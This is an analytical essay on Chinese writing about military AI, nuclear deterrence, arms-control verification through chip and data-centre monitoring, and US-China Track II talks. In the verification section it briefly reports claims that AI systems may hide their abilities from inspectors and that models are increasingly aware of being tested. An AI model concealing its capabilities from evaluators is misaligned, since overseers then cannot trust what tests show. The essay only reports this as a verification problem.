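China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on the forces that would survive an attack. Ding and Jiang see three ways AI could weaken that deterrent. First, AI could make American attacks more effective by improving the guidance, endurance and speed of aircraft and missiles. Second, they expect AI to help the United States find Chinese missile bases and submarines. They describe, for example, stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and software that combines the readings into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missiles are based and how they patrol. Third, AI could improve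 American missile defences, which would have fewer Chinese missiles to stop after an American attack.

These effects reinforce one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that China had 100 missiles, an American first strike could destroy 60 of them, and American defences could intercept 10 of the rest. Thirty would get through, enough to deter almost anyone. If better tracking raised the number destroyed to 85 and better defences could intercept 12, only three would get through. An American president might be more tempted to strike in a crisis, and Chinese leaders would face the "use it or lose it" predicament.

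A crisis could also escalate even if neither side planned to strike first. American policy requires a human decision before any use of nuclear weapons, but Ding and Jiang doubt that the rule will be much of a safeguard under pressure. They cite work at Carnegie Mellon University, in cooperation with the US military, that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. People also tend to trust machines too much. Ding and Jiang point to reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected targets in Gaza, did little more than approve its output.

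They are especially worried about such habits in nuclear forces because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so the software would have little training data. A system might mistake a strike on conventional weapons for one on the nuclear weapons based beside them. An enemy could feed it false radar signals, or its developers could build in an assumption that China is hostile, which would make it more likely to recommend aggressive action.

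Ding and Jiang's evidence of how far the United States has already applied AI to nuclear operations is uneven. They cite directly relevant experiments in which the Pentagon used AI to predict the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. But they also cite an upgrade of data storage and memory in a nuclear command network and a new warhead component that detonates at a more precise moment, neither of which necessarily involves AI. They do not rule out that the B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons and may have an unmanned version, could one day make a nuclear strike with nobody aboard. This is speculation, and they present no American plan for it.

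### Why they recommend both weapons and rules

Ding and Jiang openly describe China's response to the arms race. They name the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads, and the hypersonic DF-17. They also say that China has made breakthroughs in anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare, directed-energy weapons, drones and loitering munitions to counter the United States. Their list of China's responses to American AI therefore includes the type of weapon in the worked example above, so China's diplomats are unlikely to have proposed a definition that covers it.

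Ding and Jiang portray all of this as forced on China by American behaviour, and they do not examine how Chinese military AI might affect American confidence. Their article presents one side of a security dilemma. An American author could write the same article with the countries reversed, starting from China's missile programme and ending with the need for better American surveillance.

Companies make the race harder to stop. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, but the most advanced AI comes from private firms that profit by selling it widely. Ding and Jiang argue that more participants make an agreement harder to reach and easier to break, and that falling costs spread the technology to more countries. They also expect software to be very hard to check.

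The journals first advise China to strengthen itself by improving its chips, networks, data storage and algorithms, developing its theory of intelligent warfare, and using AI to make up for weaknesses against the United States. Some of this advice is also meant to make crises safer. Better early warning and command systems would give Chinese leaders more time and more accurate information, so they would be less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. US officials might see the same systems as preparation to fire faster.

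They then recommend that China take the lead in writing international rules. Some of their proposals go further than anything in the CISS essays:

- States would restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear forces and require a human operator to verify and approve every critical decision.
- Nuclear powers would give up "launch on warning", the practice of firing back when sensors report incoming missiles and before any have landed.
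- China and the United States would agree not to use immature technology, and not to launch adversarial attacks on AI in each other's nuclear systems. An adversarial attack feeds a system misleading data so that it makes a mistake.

Of the five levels of commitment, the limit on autonomous nuclear systems and the pledge against adversarial attacks both belong to the level that bans a use. Giving up launch on warning would restrict how nuclear forces operate, whether or not they use AI. Ding and Jiang also suggest confidence-building measures, including hotlines, advance notice of sensitive operations, and regular high-level meetings that could grow out of Track II talks.

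None of these proposals would limit how capable an AI system may become. The closest is for controls to slow the uncontrolled spread of sensitive technology, with companies helping to write the rules. Chinese writers object to American chip restrictions as containment, so they would presumably want such controls to be set internationally rather than by the United States. Ding and Jiang do not say how to distinguish the two kinds of control.

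They openly say that one reason to promote rules is to increase China's influence over international institutions and thereby constrain American use of AI to seek absolute military superiority. They also write that China and the United States share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. A Chinese official could sincerely hold both views, just as an American official could sincerely want a treaty both to slow China down and to avoid catastrophe.

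### Where Chinese writers disagree about nuclear AI

Ding and Jiang represent one side of a larger discussion. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translated extracts from Chinese journals and military publications for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. They found a near-consensus among policy experts, academics and some officers of the People's Liberation Army that AI should only assist with strategic command and that humans should make the final decision, however good the technology becomes.

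One reason is mistrust of software. A Chinese author whom Su and Yuan quote argues that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, and that people are unlikely to believe an AI system that cannot explain its instructions. Others worry that an enemy could contaminate the training data, or disguise missile launchers so that the software misidentifies them. In a newer survey, *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), Yuan also reports that trust in AI remains relatively low among Chinese analysts. Yuan co-wrote the earlier survey, so the two are not independent evidence.

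The consensus covers the final decision and leaves many other uses of AI open. Chinese authors discuss AI for early warning, intelligence analysis, missile guidance, and protecting command networks against cyber attacks. Some list more autonomous missile launchers among the possible uses. One author considers such launchers technically achievable and does not treat them as forbidden on principle, but cites obstacles in reliability, legal and moral opinion, and whether the military would trust them.

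Su and Yuan also pointed out that China's 2021 paper on military AI called for human control over weapons but did not explicitly say that this applied to nuclear command. The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden largely addressed this omission for the decision to use nuclear weapons, and brought Beijing's public position close to what Chinese experts had already been writing.

The experts disagree more about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. In Su and Yuan's survey, some authors expect better information to have a calming effect by reducing the risk of a surprise attack. Others share Ding and Jiang's fear that AI could threaten second-strike forces. One author foresees a kind of one-sided assured destruction replacing the mutual vulnerability that deterred both sides in the Cold War. Another argues that AI could do harm just by making retaliation less credible.

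Huang also argues that a country ahead in AI may be more willing to threaten the use of strategic nuclear weapons, while one losing an AI-driven conventional war may turn to smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to recover the initiative. This argument applies even if the nuclear forces use no AI. If Huang is right, a rule that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent this kind of nuclear use, because the humans in charge would be choosing to escalate.

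Chinese analysts also differ over how far nuclear powers have already brought AI into their nuclear forces. Ding and Jiang describe American AI as steadily entering every stage of nuclear operations. Yuan finds some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear power has clearly shown an intention to apply AI or autonomous systems to its nuclear weapons. Yuan also reports general confidence that strategic stability can survive, because nuclear powers protect their forces by hiding them, hardening their shelters and keeping spares. The disagreement depends partly on how nuclear AI is defined. Ding and Jiang include software that sorts satellite images for nuclear planners, while a narrower definition would cover only the weapons and the systems that launch them.

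China's own practice is even harder to judge because, as Yuan notes, there is little public information about AI in its nuclear forces. Chinese authors write at length about American systems, using American news reports and official documents, but say much less about Chinese ones. Readers therefore can't tell from these journals whether China already does the things that Chinese scholars want banned.

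### Hedge or cover

Critics such as Kania see possible advantages for China in negotiating while it arms. Kania observed that on the day of China's announcement in Geneva, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. She suggested that the proposed ban could be symbolic while making every weapon outside the five criteria look legitimate. China might also hope to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion can restrain the armed forces more easily.

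Kania supports this by comparing definitions. A Chinese military dictionary from 2011 describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Loitering munitions fit that description well, so the army's definition included weapons that the diplomats' definition left out. Kania cautions, however, that the entry was already old and military thinking had moved on.

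Long and Xu's advice fits Kania's account of official policy, written two years earlier. They want a ban, a definition that excludes existing weapons, and freedom to build weapons in case the talks fail. Su and Yuan's 2023 view of the government was similar to Kania's. They thought China was unlikely to propose any restriction on developing military AI because it was adding AI to its forces so quickly.

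Long and Xu's own reason is that the United States has withdrawn from earlier arms control treaties. It did leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, though it accused Russia of violating the latter. China belonged to neither treaty, but a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that a new American president might abandon an agreement, and that a country that had stopped its research would then need years to catch up.

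Arming during negotiations is also normal. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe and offered Moscow talks on limiting them. The new missiles gave NATO something to trade, and eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated that class of missile. Long and Xu's advice would work the same way only if China were eventually willing to give up some of what it built, and a definition that spares existing systems suggests it would not be.

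The American withdrawals explain why China would want to keep its research going, but not why the banned category should be so small. A country worried about betrayal could accept a broad ban on use, continue its research, and reserve the right to leave if others cheated. The narrow definition makes more sense if China wants to keep using most autonomous weapons whatever the United States does.

The proposal may still be sincere. Kania herself thought China's army was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because its command culture favors central control and it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. Beijing may want to ban weapons that nobody can control, since it would be giving up something its generals never wanted.

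There is less reason to suspect that Ding and Jiang's nuclear proposals are a cover story, because requiring human approval of critical nuclear decisions, forgoing launch on warning and not interfering with the other side's nuclear AI would all restrict China as well as the United States. China would gain more than the United States from some of these rules because its arsenal is smaller and it worries more about a first strike. Beijing could therefore find them attractive, and Washington would have reason to ask for something in return.

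## Chinese arguments about verification and the nuclear model

Neither China nor the United States could easily tell whether the other was following the nuclear rules that Ding and Jiang recommend. The rule that a person must approve every critical nuclear decision applies to software inside some of their most secret systems. Chinese writers who discuss verification mostly doubt that the methods of nuclear arms control would work on such software.

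Those methods relied on objects that inspectors could see. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. They needed to know the missile's size but hardly anything about its guidance system.

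### Why software is harder to inspect

In their 2020 article, Long and Xu argue that a country could pass an inspection and still keep what it had agreed to give up. Their first reason is that military and civilian AI share the same software. A program that recognises and follows people can steer a rescue drone as well as a weapon, so an inspector who finds it learns little about its purpose. Software is also very easy to copy, so a state that deletes a program in front of inspectors loses nothing if a copy survives elsewhere. It could therefore remove a capability from its weapons, keep it in a civilian product, and restore it after the inspectors had left.

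Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own human targets. An army could remove the target-selection program from its drones while a company kept selling a rescue model that finds people in rubble. Reinstalling the program might take an afternoon, whereas a country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to rebuild them. The army would still have to test the restored program on its drones and train soldiers to use it, which can leave traces, though these are much harder to detect than a missile on a truck.

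Long and Xu still call for a binding verification mechanism. The two positions are consistent if they think an agreement this easy to break is worth little without checks. A government that did not want an agreement could also use this demand to block one by insisting on a standard of proof that nobody can meet.

Ding and Jiang come to the problem through the theory of arms races. To correct a rival's exaggerated fear, a state can show that its intentions are defensive or let others check its hardware. AI gets in the way of both. A drone can scout or strike, and a missile defence that uses AI may also help a country to fire its own missiles on warning of an attack. Inspection then runs into four obstacles:

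- **Concealment.** Nuclear inspectors had materials, facilities, test sites and launchers to examine. Military AI consists largely of software, which a state can hide in ordinary computing facilities.
- **Fast updates.** Companies improve their products in short cycles, so an inspector's estimate of what a system can do soon goes out of date.
- **Opaque models.** Inspectors who gain full access may still not understand how a model was trained or what its parameters do.
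- **Deception.** Designers build AI systems to keep working under hostile pressure, and such systems may conceal their abilities from an inspector.

Ding and Jiang's version of the argument about deception is weak, because a system can keep working under pressure without hiding anything. Research on testing offers better evidence for their conclusion. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, notes that evaluators lack methods that work reliably on models increasingly aware of being tested.

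Ding and Jiang present these obstacles as reasons why American forces are opaque to China, but American inspectors in China would face all of them too. They propose international research on making AI easier to explain and control, and a joint commitment to test weapon systems strictly. Neither proposal involves inspectors, and under the joint commitment each army would apparently test its own systems and judge the results.

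### Su and Jia's case against the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, consider comparing AI to nuclear technology a trap. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, they trace it to two errors.

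Su and Jia call one mistake in comparing AI to nuclear technology the "disruptive technology error." Analysts group the two because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. Su and Jia think this is a poor basis for comparison, since two outliers from different eras may have little else in common. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited set of uses, while AI depends heavily on open-source code and has to spread widely to be of much value. Su and Jia cite the American environmentalist Denis Hayes, who contrasted nuclear power, which needs a central authority, with solar power, which suits looser management. They think AI is more like solar power in this respect.

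The risks also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where to find it. Su and Jia see AI as a case of "common ignorance" (共同无知), in which neither regulators nor developers can foresee what harm will appear or where. This also complicates verification, because an inspector has to know what counts as a violation.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) deal with that problem by separating the task of verifying a limit from the task of choosing one. An inspector can check that a developer used fewer than an agreed number of operations to train a model, even if nobody is sure that the number is right. They concede that it is hard to choose a number that prevents harm. Separating the tasks does not answer Su and Jia's worry that governments might carefully enforce a limit on the wrong thing.

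Su and Jia think it is a mistake to treat the US-China rivalry as a repeat of the US-Soviet one. The American and Soviet blocs had almost no economic ties, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's trade and supply chains. Washington and Moscow could lead on nuclear rules, but many companies and other countries have a part in AI. Nuclear controls could also concentrate on scarce uranium and plutonium and on large facilities. Su and Jia think AI controls would have to cover algorithms, data and integrated circuits as well.

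They also warn that if governments expect a nuclear-style regime for AI, those that are behind may hurry to develop the technology before the rules take effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts countries that did not have nuclear weapons when states negotiated it, and an AI treaty could do the same to countries without advanced AI.

Su and Jia propose that experts explain AI to the public through calmer comparisons, such as electricity, the internet or food safety, and discuss present harms separately from superintelligence. Governments, companies and other groups would then write international rules together, drawing on methods that countries already use at home, including risk ratings, audits and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision. These methods may work well for a regulator overseeing companies under its authority, but Washington could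 not use them to check whether the Chinese army had kept a promise, and Su and Jia do not propose another way to do so.

Their comparison with solar power also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Anyone can copy an open model, but only an organisation with thousands of scarce chips can train one of the largest. Su and Jia come close to recognising this when they write that controls should target the components through which AI spreads instead of its finished forms and functions, but they do not say that chips are such a component. They reject the American export framework of January 2025, which covered high-end chips, as a Cold War blockade, and regard DeepSeek's open release of its models as proof that the framework could not work.

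They also observe that computing power was not a bottleneck for AI until large language models took off, and that few people can foresee such changes. This is a more serious challenge to any treaty based on chips. If researchers found a method that needed far fewer chips, inspectors might go on counting them after the count had stopped indicating much about AI capabilities.

### Moving the inspection to chips and data centres

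Technical proposals from 2024 to 2026 try to address the problem of hidden software by monitoring the hardware that runs it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching the world for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately.

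A verifier who knows where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. A data centre would therefore keep a record of its work, and the verifier would rerun samples of it on another computer to check the record. The operator would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. Both countries would need to trust the verifier's computer not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but several groups could not be efficiently combined to train a large model.

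Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each meant to provide separate evidence. One consists of security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, one to intercept the data they exchange and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three could give some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

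Some of that work is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. As the title indicates, the method does not depend on a processor that both countries trust, which removes one difficulty in checking a declared site. It does not help find undeclared sites, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Scher sees whistleblowers and spies as the best hope of finding them, but they may become less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who could reveal it.

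The checks that are ready now also tend to be the most intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such visits as established but invasive. It also describes a novel, non-invasive alternative in which trusted servers send signals to a chip and estimate its location from the delay in its response. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies could make new verification technology unnecessary. That may be technically true, but it would require China to start with the deepest of the five levels of commitment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of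 Frontier AI* (2025) calls for checks that are confidential as well as trusted and visible, which instruments can achieve more easily than auditors who can read everything.

### Two training runs compared

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why monitoring chips can work for one limit but fail for another. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that speed, the chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The number of chips needed is the total operations in the training run divided by the useful operations one chip can do in the time available.

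| | Large general-purpose model | Small targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Useful operations by one chip in 90 days | about 3.1 × 10²¹ | about 3.1 × 10²¹ |
| Hardware and time | about 32,000 chips for 90 days | one chip for about 29 days |

If each chip draws 700 watts, the 32,000 chips need more than 22 megawatts, not counting cooling. The single chip would fit under a desk, but a project of that size has suppliers, a grid connection and a large staff. It also falls well within the scope of Baker and colleagues, who look only at the use of thousands of chips over several months.

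The size of the small model is an assumption, since real targeting systems vary, but so little computing power is hard to find. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls this amount "effectively undetectable". At the speed assumed here, however, eight hidden chips would need about 990 years to train the large model.

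Even the large run leaves inspectors little room for error, because 32,000 chips are only 3.2 per cent of the total in a country with a million AI chips. Spreading the work over a year would reduce the number needed to about 8,000, or 0.8 per cent. A cheat could also divide the 32,000 chips among seven sites, with 5,000 or fewer at each, if training worked as well across several sites as in one. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. Newer chips that ran four times as fast would reduce the number needed for the 90-day run to about 8,000.

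### Whose checks would they be?

Published Chinese arguments for or against these checks are hard to find. Long and Xu wrote before large language models made computing power so important. Neither Ding and Jiang nor Su and Jia discuss foreign inspectors in data centres or checks built into chips. Internal reports may discuss them, but the open literature gives little idea of what Chinese experts think about the most developed Western proposals.

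In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that from Washington's perspective, a safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". From Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong's title favours proof, so the dispute may be less about whether to verify safety claims than about who designs the evaluations.

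Beijing has reacted to the idea of tracking exported chips, one possible chip-based check. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold to China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the H20 and turn it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

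This objection was to tracking by a rival, and China might judge a treaty differently if it put the same devices in American data centres. But export enforcement and treaty verification are hard to separate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends location checks partly because they would help enforce American export controls now and could later serve an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls make monitoring easier by leaving chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. A Chinese official could read either passage as confirmation that verification is disguised containment.

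In The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025), Sun also finds it "hard to imagine" that China would cooperate closely with Washington on governance under American chip controls. This prediction applies more strongly to inspectors in data centres than to the incident channel that Beijing has accepted.

Some Western designers have anticipated the problem. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks inside chips. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring device to punish its owner, for example by switching off chips. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for such a rule.

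### Which limits survive the objections

The Chinese arguments are strongest against agreements about what military software contains or does. The table applies these arguments to limits that Chinese or Western writers have discussed and, for comparison, to a cap on weapon numbers.

| Limit | Do the objections defeat reliable checks? | Evidence still available |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on small AI models for targeting | Yes | Whistleblowers and intelligence |
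| Ban on attacks without human approval | Largely | Wreckage and records, though the attacker holds the records |
| Human approval of nuclear launches | Largely | Statements, exercises and intelligence |
| Cap on the number of drones or launchers | No | Inspectors can count them |
| Ceiling on the largest training runs | No, but secret sites remain a danger | Chip counts, work records, power use and staff |
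| Channel for AI incidents | No, since it limits no capability | Each side sees whether the other answers |

A ceiling on the computing used to train a model avoids most of Ding and Jiang's obstacles because inspectors can measure it without understanding the model. Long and Xu's point about copying still applies, since an army could take an existing civilian model, adapt it with a few chips and put it in a weapon. The ceiling would limit how capable new models became without restricting military use of existing ones.

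Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction from a technical perspective in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They expect that checks on data centres could become possible within a few years, but see severe political barriers to checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An army that let foreigners examine a drone's software would show them how to defeat the drone.

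Poor verification does not rule out an agreement. Neither the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China has cited as a model, nor the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons provides for inspections. States sign such rules when they would gain little by breaking them or never wanted the weapon much. Objections about verification are stronger against a rule that would make an army give up something it values, because each side would then have reason to cheat and to suspect the other.

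Chinese security writers' objections apply more strongly to the military limits they themselves propose than to a ceiling on frontier training, which their proposals omit.

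## What Chinese experts propose in unofficial dialogues

In Track II talks, Chinese experts discuss limits on AI directly with Americans, whereas Chinese scholars writing for journals can recommend limits without hearing an American's reply. Proposals that emerge from the talks have already faced some of the other side's objections, so they are a little closer to something governments could negotiate. But participation is voluntary, and people who think such talks are pointless don't attend.

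### How the Brookings talks work

The dialogue between CISS and Brookings grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua security forum in July 2019. Brookings afterwards asked Fu Ying about starting a dialogue on AI and national security, Xiao recalled in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams. The first round took place in October 2019. The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. They meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

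Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said in the webinar that the teams published nothing about it for the first few years, which took some pressure off the conversation. Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos about how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were especially useful. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the dangers of unreliable software. If American officers believe that China's army ignores these dangers, they have a reason to hurry and skip safety work themselves, and Chinese officers may reason the same way about the Americans.

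For the group, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which either country could have been at fault for an accident. At some meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. Schneider also found that the scenarios each side chose to write showed what that side feared most.

The teams' clearest joint product is a glossary of AI terms published in August 2024. Dong, who joined the working group on terminology in 2023, said its members looked for wording they could all accept and also tried to find out why the two countries understood terms like "meaningful human control" differently. Most other publications come from one side. Each team has issued its own research reports, and the recent policy proposals are by individual authors, who publish side by side without endorsing each other's proposals.

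Xiao said the Chinese side had a pool of nearly 30 experts. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Agreement among such people shows which ideas a Chinese expert with official contacts can defend to well-connected Americans and then publish. It is much weaker evidence about the views of Chinese officers who never attend. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the format gives governments "total deniability". Beijing can let scholars try out an idea, see how the Americans respond, and then disown it.

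The Chinese team's views on artificial general intelligence may help explain why the talks have produced no proposal for a ceiling on frontier AI, since someone who doubts that AGI is coming has less reason to want a limit on building it. In January 2025 Lu did not believe that the current technical path would lead to AGI, and Dong said many people in China doubted that large language models were the only way to reach it. Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely about when it would arrive. On military AI, Lu said restraint was crucial in development as well as use, but did not name any system that China should forgo.

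### Which military uses to govern first

In November 2025 participants published *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange about priorities. It opens with an essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, followed by separately signed replies from Kahl, Sun and Xiao. Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: a malfunction or a government's decision starts it, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the harmed country responds, perhaps with AI systems that can also fail. China and the United States cannot write rules for every possible cause at once, so they need an agreed way to choose which to address first.

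Sisson considers ranking the causes by risk (probability multiplied by seriousness). Governments could also count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might start a crisis, or begin with the systems armies will be able to use soonest. She finds no reason to trust one method more than the others.

Ranking by risk is difficult because the order can depend on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an error by a surveillance drone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crisis in a given year and would do 10 units of harm. Multiplying the two gives a score of 1. A false alarm in a nuclear warning system would do 10,000 units of harm, so it would score 10 and rank above the drone error if its probability were 0.1 per cent, but score 0.1 and rank below it if its probability were 0.001 per cent. There is too little data on how military AI fails to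 say which probability is closer to the truth.

Sun would start with the systems closest to deployment while watching for immature technologies that might suddenly become usable. Xiao does not choose a method. In a reply that CISS posted on 18 November 2025, Xiao treats the lack of an agreed method as a symptom of the security dilemma and writes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". Xiao suggests that the two countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices. Sisson had asked about military systems, so this answer largely shifts the discussion to easier subjects.

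Americans in the dialogue expect less trust. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. By September 2026 Xiao had moved closer to this view, arguing that practical cooperation was possible despite distrust, although official talks would still need "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

The replies also show why the teams spent so long on vocabulary. Sun and Xiao both call for "red lines" but mean different things by the term. Sun wants China, the United States and other technological powers to agree on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits. Xiao wants each country to identify the sensitive areas in which it will not cooperate, and then to stop enlarging them. Treating both proposals as calls for bans would therefore overstate Chinese support for them.

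Sun's reply is more demanding in other ways too. He would allow some surveillance and logistics systems to run without constant human control, but wants people to control or supervise nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attack. Armies must also be able to demonstrate this control, he argues, because the human role is often little more than formal approval. He also suggests that states give advance notice when they deploy AI systems. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, asks only for notice of exercises that involve such systems, which would reveal less. Six months later, however, Sun advised against rushing into substantive military talks.

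### Rules for nuclear command systems

About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs an American paper by Sisson with a Chinese one by Jiang Tianjiao. Jiang also co-wrote the 2025 journal article with Ding Yi on American AI and strategic stability. He supports similar rules in both, which should count as one expert's opinion.

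AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports Sisson's argument that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals by 17 September.

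Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. For example, one army might say that an officer is in control if he has ten seconds to reject a machine's recommendation, while the other might require an officer to examine the evidence and approve each strike.

Jiang had gone further in May 2026 in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group that works on nuclear risks. He proposes that China and the United States explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems inside each other's NC3. It would rule out cyberattacks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI system learns from. Kahl had suggested a similar-sounding pledge in 2025, but his would bar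 each side from using AI to interfere with the other's NC3 rather than protect the AI systems inside it.

| Attack on the other country's NC3 | Kahl, 2025 | Jiang, May 2026 | Sisson, September 2026 | Jiang, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hits AI or related systems | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer orders an attack that uses AI | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hits AI or related systems | Not covered | Not covered |
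| An officer poisons the data of an AI system without using AI | Not covered | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |

In their proposals, Chinese and American experts agree most fully that software should not attack without an order. This is also the easiest rule to accept, since no commander wants a program to start a cyberattack on a nuclear-armed state by itself. Armies may still want to keep the option of attacks that officers order. In his brief, Jiang criticizes an American strategy called "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before anyone fires them, partly by cutting their command links. His pledge would restrict that strategy, at least where the links depend on AI.

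It would also be hard to apply. Jiang notes that the parts of a nuclear command network may be widely scattered and include civilian systems, and wants the two countries to work out how to distinguish them from other systems. Each army would have to know which computers to leave alone, but a list of protected computers would also show an attacker what to target. Sun had already suggested in 2025 that separating nuclear from conventional systems might be impractical, because many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both kinds of forces.

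Jiang also wants the leaders to reaffirm the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He says its purpose is to secure the national leadership's "absolute control" against unauthorised people as well as machines. Beijing may have accepted the principle partly because it protects the top leaders' authority. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan similarly notes that China considers AI's risks to the Party and the regime as well as to international security.

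### Nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms

The most ambitious part of Jiang's brief is a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms, such as drones and robotic submarines, in three stages:

1. China and the United States promise not to deploy such systems in disputed areas and hotspots, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.
2. They consult other countries about extending the ban to the whole world.
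3. States discuss a treaty against autonomous delivery vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

On the five levels of commitment, the promise in the first stage would count as a ban on a particular use in certain places. Jiang does not propose stopping research on the vehicles or banning unmanned platforms that carry conventional weapons. Still, the idea resembles traditional arms control more than most Chinese proposals on AI do, because it concerns objects that a state either deploys or does not.

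The first stage would suit China well. A May 2026 opinion article in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review* (2026) complained that some Americans wanted to develop nuclear-capable autonomous systems and deploy them in the Asia-Pacific. Jiang's promise would keep such weapons away from China's coast, while China could still base its nuclear missiles on its own territory. The United States has no comparable hotspot off its shores, so it might ask for something in return or insist on starting with the global ban, under which both countries would give up the same thing everywhere.

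Checking the promise would also be difficult. A navy that detects an underwater drone may not be able to tell whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Jiang admits that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances" on AI and nuclear weapons, but argues that doing nothing would make the security dilemma worse. His admission is consistent with the obstacles to inspection that he and Ding described a year earlier.

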